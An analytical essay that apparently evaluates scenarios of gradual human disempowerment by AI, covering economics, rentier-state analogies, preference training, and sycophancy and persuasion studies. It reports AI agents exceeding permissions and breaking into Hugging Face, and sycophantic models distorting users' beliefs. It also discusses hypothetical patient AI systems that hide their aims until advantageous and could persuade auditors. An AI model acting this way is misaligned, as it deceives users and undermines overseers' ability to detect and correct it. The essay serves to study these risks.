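2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
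4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on each other, so drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually unable even to feed and protect themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Votes, strikes and boycotts are explicit control. Kulveit and colleagues call the other kind of influence implicit alignment, using "alignment" to mean how well a whole society, not just an AI system, satisfies what people want. A dictator who ignores public opinion still needs soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that wants a productive economy needs educated workers, so it pays for schools. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than explicit control,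 and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. For the same reason, nobody can test the claim directly, so the evidence has to come from societies that needed their people a bit less than others did.

Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all do their jobs, mostly for their own benefit. She can pay for it mainly because she also does paid work. If AI did everyone's work, including hers, the coffee might be cheaper than ever, but she would need another way to pay for it, such as income from shares or a government benefit.

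Two US figures, which the authors looked up in December 2024, support this picture. Consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and the labour share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People are therefore the main buyers, and as workers they receive most of the income.

The figures don't show what would happen to the 70% if the 60% disappeared. As in the circular flow, households that own the firms could keep spending without wages. Consumer spending could also stay at 70% if a few thousand rich families did nearly all the buying, because the statistic counts spending by any household. Anyone who bases a scenario on these numbers has to explain who gets the money that used to go to workers.

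### Why firms would go on replacing people

Kulveit and colleagues list four pressures towards adopting AI. The most obvious is competition. If AI becomes better and faster at choosing investments and suppliers, a company whose managers check every decision will lose out to one whose managers don't.

AI is also easier to scale, which makes automated firms attractive to investors. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, but each new human expert takes years to train.

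Regulation also encourages firms to replace workers with AI, because employers pay taxes and social contributions on human workers and have to follow minimum-wage and safety rules, with few equivalents for AI. If a worker costs $50,000 in wages and $10,000 in payroll taxes, a firm saves money by replacing her with a system that costs $55,000, even though that is more than her wage.

The fourth pressure comes from expectations. A student won't spend ten years training for a job she expects to disappear, and employers won't pay to train her. Skilled workers then become scarce, and firms have to automate sooner than they otherwise would.

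Governments could correct the tax difference fairly easily, but competition is much harder to deal with because a country that holds back may lose ground to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies.

### Two ways it could end

In the milder ending, relative disempowerment, the economy grows quickly. The labour share falls towards zero, but people may live well on investments, government redistribution or a universal basic income. AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more of the economic decisions. Eventually, almost all activity might go into AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure for calculations that no person understands or can use. Measured growth would stay high throughout. The authors regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls,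 because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. Readers who care only about whether people live comfortably may not mind it much.

Absolute disempowerment can happen in the same booming economy, because AI systems and people need some of the same land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $20,000 of it on food, housing and energy. Its income then doubles to $100,000, but competition from automated firms raises the cost of those basics sixfold, to $120,000. The household can no longer afford the basics it used to buy, even if AI-made films cost almost nothing. Producers might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need.

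Prices supply a mechanism that Critch's story lacked, since people lose the farmland to a higher bidder and no firm has to destroy it. The money for the higher bid must come either from AI systems pursuing their own aims or from much richer people who want the land for something else. The household goes hungry in both cases, but the two cases need different remedies.

### How economy, state and culture weaken each other

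Governments could in principle repair the damage by taxing and redistributing, but Kulveit and colleagues spend much of the paper explaining why this might not work. States currently need people to pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and obey most laws voluntarily. AI companies could provide the revenue instead, and AI systems could do the policing, with better surveillance and no risk of officers sympathising with protesters. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and to draft those laws.

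The argument about culture is similar. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, and communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail, which limited the damage. If AI systems produce, pass on and consume much of the culture, an idea can last even if the people who hold it die out. Culture also shapes what people want, so they may not object to the change. The paper notes that some people already campaign against the stigma of romantic relationships with AI.

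If a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone a basic income, household incomes recover. But the government now gets its money from the firms, and citizens get theirs from the government, so the government gains leverage over citizens, who lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. The firms can also spend part of their profits on lobbying or buying media companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence policy and public attitudes. In their terms, redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state, just when the state also needs its citizens less.

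Influence of this kind can also help people. For example, public disapproval can cripple an industry by making it hard to recruit, though it can't hurt a fully automated firm in this way. The authors claim that the links between economy, state and culture don't inherently favour human interests. This shows that repair won't happen automatically, not that it will fail, and they say intervention is still possible.

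None of this requires misaligned AI, since every system might do exactly what its user asked. But obedient AI could also help people notice the problem and coordinate against it. Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other measures, AI delegates that represent people's interests, but say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

They don't give a probability themselves, but they quote Critch, who in 2024 put an additional 50% on humanity gradually ceding control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is his personal judgement and doesn't come from a model.

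### What oil states suggest about AI states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can remove leaders by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley companies, for example, did their programmers' laundry because programmers were valuable and could leave. If AI does the work, schools, salaries and public services no longer bring a return, and the organisations that paid for them have less reason to continue. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

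Drago and Laine accept the common reply that parents will still want human teachers, but doubt that anyone will have an incentive to fund the schools.

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have more poverty and slower growth than countries with more varied economies. A state funded by oil revenue, known as a rentier state, has less need to develop its people into taxpayers. Drago and Laine's first example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals, while an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is rather weak evidence for their mechanism, because untapped minerals don't fund a government, and in the passage they quote, the World Bank blames conflict, upheaval and authoritarian rule.

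Their comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is more informative. From 1995 to 2014 both countries had resource revenues slightly above $8,000 per person, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the money.

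Similar revenue led to very different treatment of the population. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the wealth to stay in power when they face a serious threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this, but don't expect the threat of revolt to protect people from AI-powered autocracies. A ruler can withdraw concessions once the threat has passed, and one with AI surveillance and autonomous drones might never face a threat at all.

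Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best-off in the world. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable, fairly honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

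Other countries, including Saudi Arabia, try to escape by building industries that employ people. Saudi Arabia has reason to do this because demand for oil may fall and its oil will run out. A state that got its revenue from AI would have no such deadline.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. On average, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of OECD countries' revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75% from oil. Drago and Laine would take a similar reliance on AI companies in rich countries as a sign that the curse is taking hold. But Norway and Congo have almost the same share, and their citizens live very different lives. The indicator may show that the incentive has changed, but it is a weak guide to how a government will respond.

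Scholars also disagree about the resource curse itself. Most published studies find that resource wealth harms democracy, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only in certain places or periods, or a benefit. One commenter on the announcement of *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard account of the resource curse outright. Another argued that an AI able to automate the whole economy would be so dangerous that job losses would be a minor worry.

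Drago and Laine point out that the comparison could also understate the problem. Even an oil state needs people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. No country has yet earned its income with almost no workers, so Norway's success shows only that good institutions can survive a large windfall while most citizens still work.

Drago and Laine answer the critics' question about customers. In their scenario, most businesses that sell to the public, such as café chains, fail once their customers have no money. Landlords and energy companies do better than ever by selling to governments, AI firms and the very rich. Those buyers might want territory, a colony on Mars, personal pleasure or security. Drago and Laine expect people to control these organisations, "at least for a while". Later, much of the economy could run in loops that don't include human consumers.

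### A chain to test link by link

These arguments use different parts of the same chain:

1. Work loses value. AI does most jobs more cheaply than people, and wages fall. A lower labour share isn't enough, since wages can rise while other income rises faster.
2. Income falls. Profits, benefits and gifts don't make up for the lost wages.
3. Buyers lose weight. Ordinary people account for so little of total spending that their wants no longer shape what firms produce.
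4. Owners lose command. People still hold the shares, but they no longer decide what the companies do.
5. AI systems direct spending. They decide what the economy buys, for purposes that no person chose.

The links don't have to come in this order. Buyers can lose weight while their incomes rise, as long as the rest of the economy grows faster, and owners could lose command of their companies while most people still had jobs. The authors also need different links:

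| Link | Christiano | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues | Drago and Laine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work loses value | No | Yes, within the automated firms | Yes | Yes |
| Income falls | No | No | Only for absolute disempowerment | Yes |
| Buyers lose weight | No, but firms manipulate them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owners lose command | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems direct spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

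The entries for Drago and Laine describe their main scenario. Drago and Laine also mention human extinction as the worst case, which would probably need the last two links as well.

Kulveit and colleagues propose checking the last two links by measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. The labour share wouldn't show either.

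Evidence against one link can defeat one author's scenario without affecting another's. Reliable, generous benefits would break the chain at the second link and remove most of what Drago and Laine fear, but they would make little difference to Critch's scenario, in which displaced workers have good pensions and cheap goods from the start. Evidence that shareholders will keep full control of their companies would be a serious problem for Critch's scenario, but Drago and Laine already expect people to stay in control of the powerful organisations and worry that those people will have no reason to share.

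## Check whether customers shape what AI systems pursue

In Christiano's scenario, firms manipulate their customers, and in Critch's, automated companies drift towards aims that no shareholder chose. Critics can reasonably ask how such firms stay in business. A company that sells AI earns money by giving people what they want, so it has a strong reason to build systems that pursue the same things. If customers have that much influence, a scenario in which popular AI products have quite different aims needs to explain why customer demand didn't prevent this.

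A reader can check this by finding each point in the scenario where somebody chooses between versions of the system. A trainer scores its answers, a manager decides whether to release it, and a customer decides whether to renew the subscription. The reader can then ask what each of these people can see, and whether the system has already changed what they want.

### The product argument

Suppose two firms sell AI bookkeepers for $1,000 a year. One product sends money to the wrong place at one client in 200 each year, and the average loss is $50,000. If the seller must compensate its clients, the fault costs it $250 per client per year, a quarter of its revenue. If not, clients who know about the fault will want about $250 off the price. Either way, the firm gains by repairing the fault for less than $250 a client, and it may have to withdraw the product if it can't.

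The product argument applies the same reasoning to an AI system's aims. An AI bookkeeper that took money for its own purposes would cost its clients even more, so they should drop it even faster. Drexler's model of AI services rests partly on a similar expectation about what developers will choose to build.

The argument holds only if clients know about the fault or courts can establish who caused the loss. The seller must also be able to pay. A firm worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to worry about at most a tenth of the harm. Liability is therefore weakest for the very large disasters that risk scenarios describe.

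In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) imagine someone telling a robot to get paper clips from the shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might break traffic laws or steal the clips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They argue that people would trust an AI system with important decisions only after it had done well at less important ones, where a system without common sense would fail.

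*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" to describe how a technology reaches people. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since the paper counts electricity and the internet as normal too. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products that firms build with it, such as a code editor. Individuals then start using the products, and eventually people and organisations adapt to them. He stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. On this view, a bad system has to get past several groups of people before it can do much damage.

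Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the same theme in later work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, says they will spend more of their time on the medium-term future of AI. In February 2026, they announced a paper on the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it. This gap gives customers a reason to be careful. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Companies may accept that rate for drafting emails, but few would accept it for running the payroll.

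*AI is not normal technology*, a forum reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't show AI resembles earlier technologies. The same caution applies to the product argument. Slow adoption gives people more chances to reject a bad system, but those chances help only if the fault shows while people can still reject it.

### A shelved model and a dropped pledge

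Two decisions from 2026 make a useful test, because in each a leading developer had to weigh safety against its commercial position.

In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This is close to what the product argument predicts, because OpenAI held back a product it could have sold.

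It is weaker evidence that customers caused the decision. They had never used the model, and OpenAI may have worried more about regulators, lawsuits or the harm itself. The fault also had to appear in a test before anyone could act on it. Shelving a release also keeps a model from customers but doesn't by itself stop the developer from using it.

A February decision by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fits the argument less well. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

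If customers reliably punished developers who took risks, a company that paused could expect to win business from rivals that carried on. The new policy suggests that Anthropic expected to lose more than it gained by pausing. Customers may prefer the most capable product among those that seem safe enough, and a company that pauses would be offering them an older one. But the pledge was about development, and a company can keep developing while holding the products it sells to a high standard, so the decision is better evidence about competitive pressure than about the quality of Anthropic's products.

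### Training rewards a measurable stand-in

Developers can't put "what customers want" directly into a system, so they need a score for each answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements. Developers then use the preference model's scores as the reward when they train the assistant. They now also use examples that AI systems generate from written principles, among other methods, but human feedback is still central.

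Most of this feedback records what people thought of an answer shortly after reading it. A woman who asks whether to leave her job can rate the reply immediately, but may not know for a year whether the advice was good.

More information about what customers want gets lost inside the company. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants meaningful connection with other people. The software that recommends posts to her measures this as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. At each stage, someone can score well on the measure being used while she gets less of what she wanted.

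Small faults in a score matter more when developers optimise harder for it. Suppose one reply in five flatters the user, and the score always ranks flattering replies first. If the system writes a single reply, it flatters the user 20% of the time. If it writes ten and sends the highest-scoring one, the user gets flattery whenever at least one of the ten is flattering, which happens about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10).

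Sharma and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a real preference model. They used 360 artificial prompts, chosen to lead an assistant to make a judgement that belonged to the user, such as whether the user had behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model chose among them. Giving the preference model more replies to choose from did not much change how often it chose one that made the judgement for the user.

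The preference model was much better than the faulty score in my example would be, but it still didn't protect users. The AI grader was noisy and sometimes classified nearly identical replies differently, so the true effect is uncertain. Because developers train on a stand-in for what customers want, a scenario can include sincere developers and still end up with systems that pursue something slightly different, though not always the opposite.

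### Customers see the work, not the aim behind it

One of Christiano's influence-seeking systems would keep a customer's accounts as carefully as an honest AI bookkeeper would, so a customer who sees only the accounts can't tell the two apart.

How much a clean record should reassure a customer depends on how an AI bookkeeper with hidden aims would behave. Suppose a bookkeeper without hidden aims never misbehaves, and the customer initially sees a 10% chance that hers has them. If one with hidden aims would misbehave on one job in 100, it would have only about a 0.004% chance (0.99^1000) of completing 1,000 jobs without an incident. After 1,000 clean jobs, her suspicion should fall to about one in 200,000. But if it would behave perfectly until it had something big to gain, both kinds of bookkeeper would have the same clean record, and her suspicion should stay at 10%.

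Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about less important tasks works very well against clumsy systems, including the robot that steals paper clips, but poorly against patient ones. Anyone proposing a scenario with a patient system should explain how the system came to have a hidden aim, how it determines when to wait, and why the developer doesn't find out. Unlike customers, developers can stage situations in which misbehaviour seems advantageous, or examine the system's internal workings. These methods may fail, but they can provide evidence beyond the system's clean record with customers.

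### Developers use their models before anyone buys them

AI companies often first use their most capable systems internally. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The exact percentage deserves some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

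A developer that uses its own model is also a well-informed customer, because it can read the logs and change the training. But it mainly wants faster research and may accept risks that a bank or a hospital wouldn't. If the model also helps design its successor, a flaw in its aims could pass to the next model before anyone outside the company has used either one.

AI systems can also do serious harm during testing, before anyone buys them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July, though no customer had asked them to.

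This gap matters a great deal for *AI 2027*, whose fictional company keeps its strongest model for its own research, but less for a scenario about AI tutors or shop assistants, where the damage happens through products people use every day. An author whose scenario depends on internal use should say how long the strongest model stays inside the company and who there can stop it.

### Users may like a system that misleads them

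So far the product argument has assumed that customers' wants are fixed. Kulveit thinks this assumption is unsafe when the seller is far more capable than the buyer. If AI can change what people want, their satisfaction is no longer good evidence that it serves them.

In a mild case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it because it agreed with users and flattered them too much (BBC, *Update that made ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic pulled*, 2025). AI researchers usually call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI later explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and that the people who tried the update before release had seemed to like it.

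The quick withdrawal supports the product argument. But the update had passed a test of what users liked, and public complaints about very obvious behaviour led to the correction. A milder version would be harder to notice.

Milder versions seem to be common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

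Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system over eight turns.

| | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
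|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Change in how far people felt in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Change in willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got approval with people who got disapproval. The approval group also rated the replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality and, in the first and third experiments, were 13% more likely to say they would use the system again. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

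In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Those told it was an AI trusted it less, but its reply influenced their judgement just as much, so a notice saying "this is AI" would probably not have protected them.

The live chat in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues has an important weakness. The researchers told the disapproving system to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, rather than to judge them fairly. They had also deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to think that they had done nothing wrong. The experiment shows that an AI system's verdict can move people's opinions in either direction, but not how much harm the flattering verdict does. The imagined conflicts are clearer, because other people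 had already judged the behaviour to be wrong.

The experiments also don't show that people later use the flattering system more. Participants only reported what they expected to do, usually after a single session. Still, a firm that looked only at these ratings would choose the flattering system in all three experiments.

### How Claude's users rated conversations that could disempower them

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They used AI classifiers so that researchers didn't have to read private chats. They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone deeply values, so the study mostly measures the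 potential for disempowerment.

In the worst cases, Claude confirmed elaborate beliefs about persecution, confidently passed moral judgement on someone's partner, or wrote whole sequences of romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Such cases were rare. Severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

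The rate also depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Someone who asks whether her boyfriend loves her can't test the answer the way a programmer can by running the code.

To see what users thought, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated thumbs up more often than average.

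The ratings were different when the transcript showed signs that harm had already happened. Users gave low ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that didn't fit their own values. Users expressed regret in many of these conversations, and some said of a message they had sent that "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got above-average ratings. Customers seem to give low ratings for mistakes they recognise, but high ratings for some that they don't.

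I find this the most informative result in the study, but it has several limits. People choose whether to leave a rating, and they rate the conversation as a whole, so they may have liked something else about it. Nobody knows how they would have rated a franker reply. The potential for disempowerment also rose in the rated conversations over the year to late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or the people using them had changed. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they had access to data that outsiders don't have, but the company was also studying its own product.

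### How far AI can move people on purpose

Flattery may be an accident of training, but customers can deliberately buy persuasive AI, often to influence other people. A charity that buys a persuasive AI fundraiser will be satisfied if donations rise, whatever the donors later think about it.

The best measurements come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

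AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did. Ordinary online workers managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters 8.3. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had since practised against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing which partners had made things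 up.

In a separate experiment, participants talked with either an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Donating is closer to consumer demand than stating an opinion about policy, because participants gave up money they could have kept.

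The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

These figures give a rough basis for judging scenarios in which AI persuades people. A paid participant who reads for 14 minutes will often change her opinion somewhat, but most of the change later disappears. Persuading a government to hand over factories would take much more, such as years of daily contact, control over what officials read, or advice that keeps proving useful. Future systems may be more persuasive than the ones in these experiments, but a scenario's author should still explain where the extra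 influence comes from. "It is superintelligent" is a weak explanation if the rest of the plot depends on that influence.

### Why satisfied customers are weak evidence

Suppose a firm tests two assistants, one frank and one flattering. By the standards users held beforehand, the frank one deserves 7 out of 10 and the flattering one 5. The frank assistant doesn't change those standards, so its users give it a 7. The flattering one gradually teaches its users to think advice is good when it agrees with them, and they give it an 8. The firm sells the flattering assistant and its customers renew, so all the data the firm collects supports its choice.

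The 8 is a sincere rating, but the product helped set the standard by which its users judged it, so the two scores don't measure the same thing. People overlook this when they cite rising sales or high ratings as proof that AI systems pursue what users want. Sales show that people want the product now, but not whether they would have wanted it before it changed them.

A change in what someone wants can also be an improvement. A good music teacher changes what her pupils enjoy, and most of them are glad of it. Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes that people would endorse after thinking them over from changes due to manipulation or outside pressure. They argue that a simple record of choices isn't enough to tell the two apart, because it leaves out people's reasons.

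To tell which kind of change a scenario describes, a reader can ask whether users would still approve if they learned how it happened. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often called the flattering system objective, fair or honest. If they approved of it only because they believed this, they might change their minds once they learned it was flattering them.

A developer could, at least in principle, collect better evidence than ratings. It could ask users again after several months, when they know how the advice turned out. It could ask other people affected by the advice, such as the colleague on the other side of a quarrel. Or it could give a frank assistant to some users at random and compare how their lives go with those of other users, without relying on how much they liked it. A scenario in which the developer notices nothing is harder to believe if it does these things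 than if it only counts subscriptions.

### Whether competition, reputation and regulation can correct this

Defenders of the product argument can reply that markets have dealt with misleading products before. A rival can offer a more honest assistant, newspapers can expose a manipulative one, and governments can ban the worst practices.

Competition should reduce flattery most where buyers can check the results. An employer loses money if its coding assistant praises bad code. Many buyers also purchase AI for other people to use, so it doesn't flatter the person who pays. Competition should help less with personal advice. Judging by the ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a firm that switched to a franker assistant might lose users to a more flattering one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Some people want frank advice and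 may pay for it, but a niche product for them wouldn't change what everyone else uses.

Reputational pressure worked quickly in the GPT-4o case, where many people could see the same obvious fault and compare examples. Journalists would have much less to report if a system influenced each user differently, in private and by small amounts.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits before release to measure how readily a model approves of harmful behaviour. These audits would address flattery directly, without relying on users to notice it or be unhappy with it. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could try to persuade its auditors. Fixed tests and records of the system's behaviour give it less opportunity to do so than a long conversation with an inspector.

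These corrections take time, so their value depends on how fast the scenario unfolds. If flattering assistants slowly make people worse at handling disagreements, researchers and governments may have years to respond, and the author should explain why they don't respond. If a company's internal system causes a disaster within weeks, bad reviews and new laws will come too late, and the outcome depends mostly on whether the company's own staff notice the problem and can stop it.

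## Check whether human work keeps its value

Several of the market scenarios start with AI doing most jobs more cheaply than people. Wages can then collapse even if people still have work. The usual objection is comparative advantage, which says there will always be work for people because they will be relatively better at something, however good AI gets. But their wages depend on how much it costs to get the same work from a machine and on whether buyers care that a person does it, so a reader should look for both in the scenario.

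### Two workers and two goods

Suppose an AI system and a woman called Maria can both write reports and cook meals, and the AI is faster at both.

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Maria | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Each has ten hours. If the AI spends eight hours on reports and two on cooking, and Maria splits her day evenly, they produce 805 reports and 50 meals. If Maria instead cooks all day, she makes 20 meals. The AI can then cook the other 30 in an hour and a half and write 850 reports in the remaining time. They end up with the same number of meals and 45 more reports, even though Maria is worse at both tasks.

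Maria gains if she gets more than half a report for each meal, and the AI's owner gains if he gives her fewer than five. An hour of her cooking saves the AI a tenth of an hour, so he would pay her at most what that time is worth. If reports sell for $5 each, an hour of the AI's time is worth $500, and Maria can earn up to $50 an hour.

### What changes when the AI can be copied

Now suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI for $2 an hour. The numbers in the table stay the same, and Maria should still cook. But the owner no longer has to take the AI off its reports to get a meal cooked, because a second copy can cook it. A tenth of a machine-hour now costs 20 cents, so nobody will pay Maria more than 20 cents an hour. Kulveit points out in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that if you can start another copy, the opportunity cost of the AI's time is only the cost of running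 that copy.

The cap on the wage is therefore

machine-hours needed to do an hour of her work × price of a machine-hour.

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year could earn up to $100,000 if computing power is scarce and costs $500 an hour, but only up to $400 if it costs $2 an hour.

A wage of 20 cents an hour would be less terrible if everything else became cheap too. Competition would push the price of cooking a meal down to 10 cents, so an hour's wage would still cover two meals. But her rent might not fall. If her room still cost $500 a month, she would have to work 2,500 hours to pay for it, and a month has only about 730 hours.

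Much therefore depends on whether computing power stays scarce. Econlib argues that it will, even though the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Data centres need land and electricity, and cheaper computing encourages people to find more uses for it. Econlib also concludes that chips can become only about 140 times denser, because today's transistor gates are spaced about 48 nanometres apart and the smallest physically possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres.

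The argument about demand is stronger than the one about transistors. The 140 is a ratio of lengths, but a chip has an area, so if both dimensions could shrink that far, the gain would be nearly 20,000-fold. Companies can also build more chips, or write software that needs less computing for the same job. Better software can hurt Maria even when computing power stays expensive. If the AI becomes ten times faster at cooking but no faster at anything else, and a machine-hour still costs $500, the cap falls from $50 to $5.

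### Gains from trade are not a living wage

The theorem that trade benefits both sides doesn't imply that people will be able to live on what they earn, though people commonly assume it does. The theorem compares what Maria gets by trading with what she could get on her own, and either amount may be too little to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people in poor countries can trade too, yet around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and about a billion can't afford a healthy diet. Krier, who built an online tool to illustrate comparative advantage between people and AI, agreed in a reply that comparative advantage isn't enough to ensure that people flourish.

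According to the same post, the world has 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe has 90% fewer. Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote for benefits, so the comparison is about demand for human work, not what will happen to people.

The mistake is easy to spot because the text goes straight from "people will have a comparative advantage" to "people will have jobs" without mentioning a wage. The opposite mistake is to assume that human work is worthless as soon as AI is better at it. When an hour of machine time costs $500, Maria earns a good living from a job that the AI does ten times faster.

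Kulveit adds that very cheap labour may be impossible to sell. He thinks comparative advantage is consistent with wages 10,000 times below the minimum wage. At that level, small frictions matter a lot, such as people working too slowly for the machines around them or not understanding how AI systems communicate with each other. If instructing Maria and checking her work costs 30 cents an hour, and her work saves 20 cents, an employer loses money even if she works for free.

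Her hour of cooking saves only six minutes of machine time. If supervising her takes an AI six minutes of machine time, nothing is saved, however cheap computing power is.

### Restrepo's model of wages after AGI

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, derives the same kind of cap for a whole economy. He assumes a finite amount of computing power can replicate any kind of work, although some work may take so much that nobody automates it. He also assumes the total supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

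He then distinguishes between bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without its price rising that way. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

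In the long run, computers do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of this work for people. Suppose only people produced energy, while AI did everything else. The AI's output would grow every year, but a fixed number of people would keep producing about the same amount of energy, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy. It would then be worth using some computing power to produce energy too.

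In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H).

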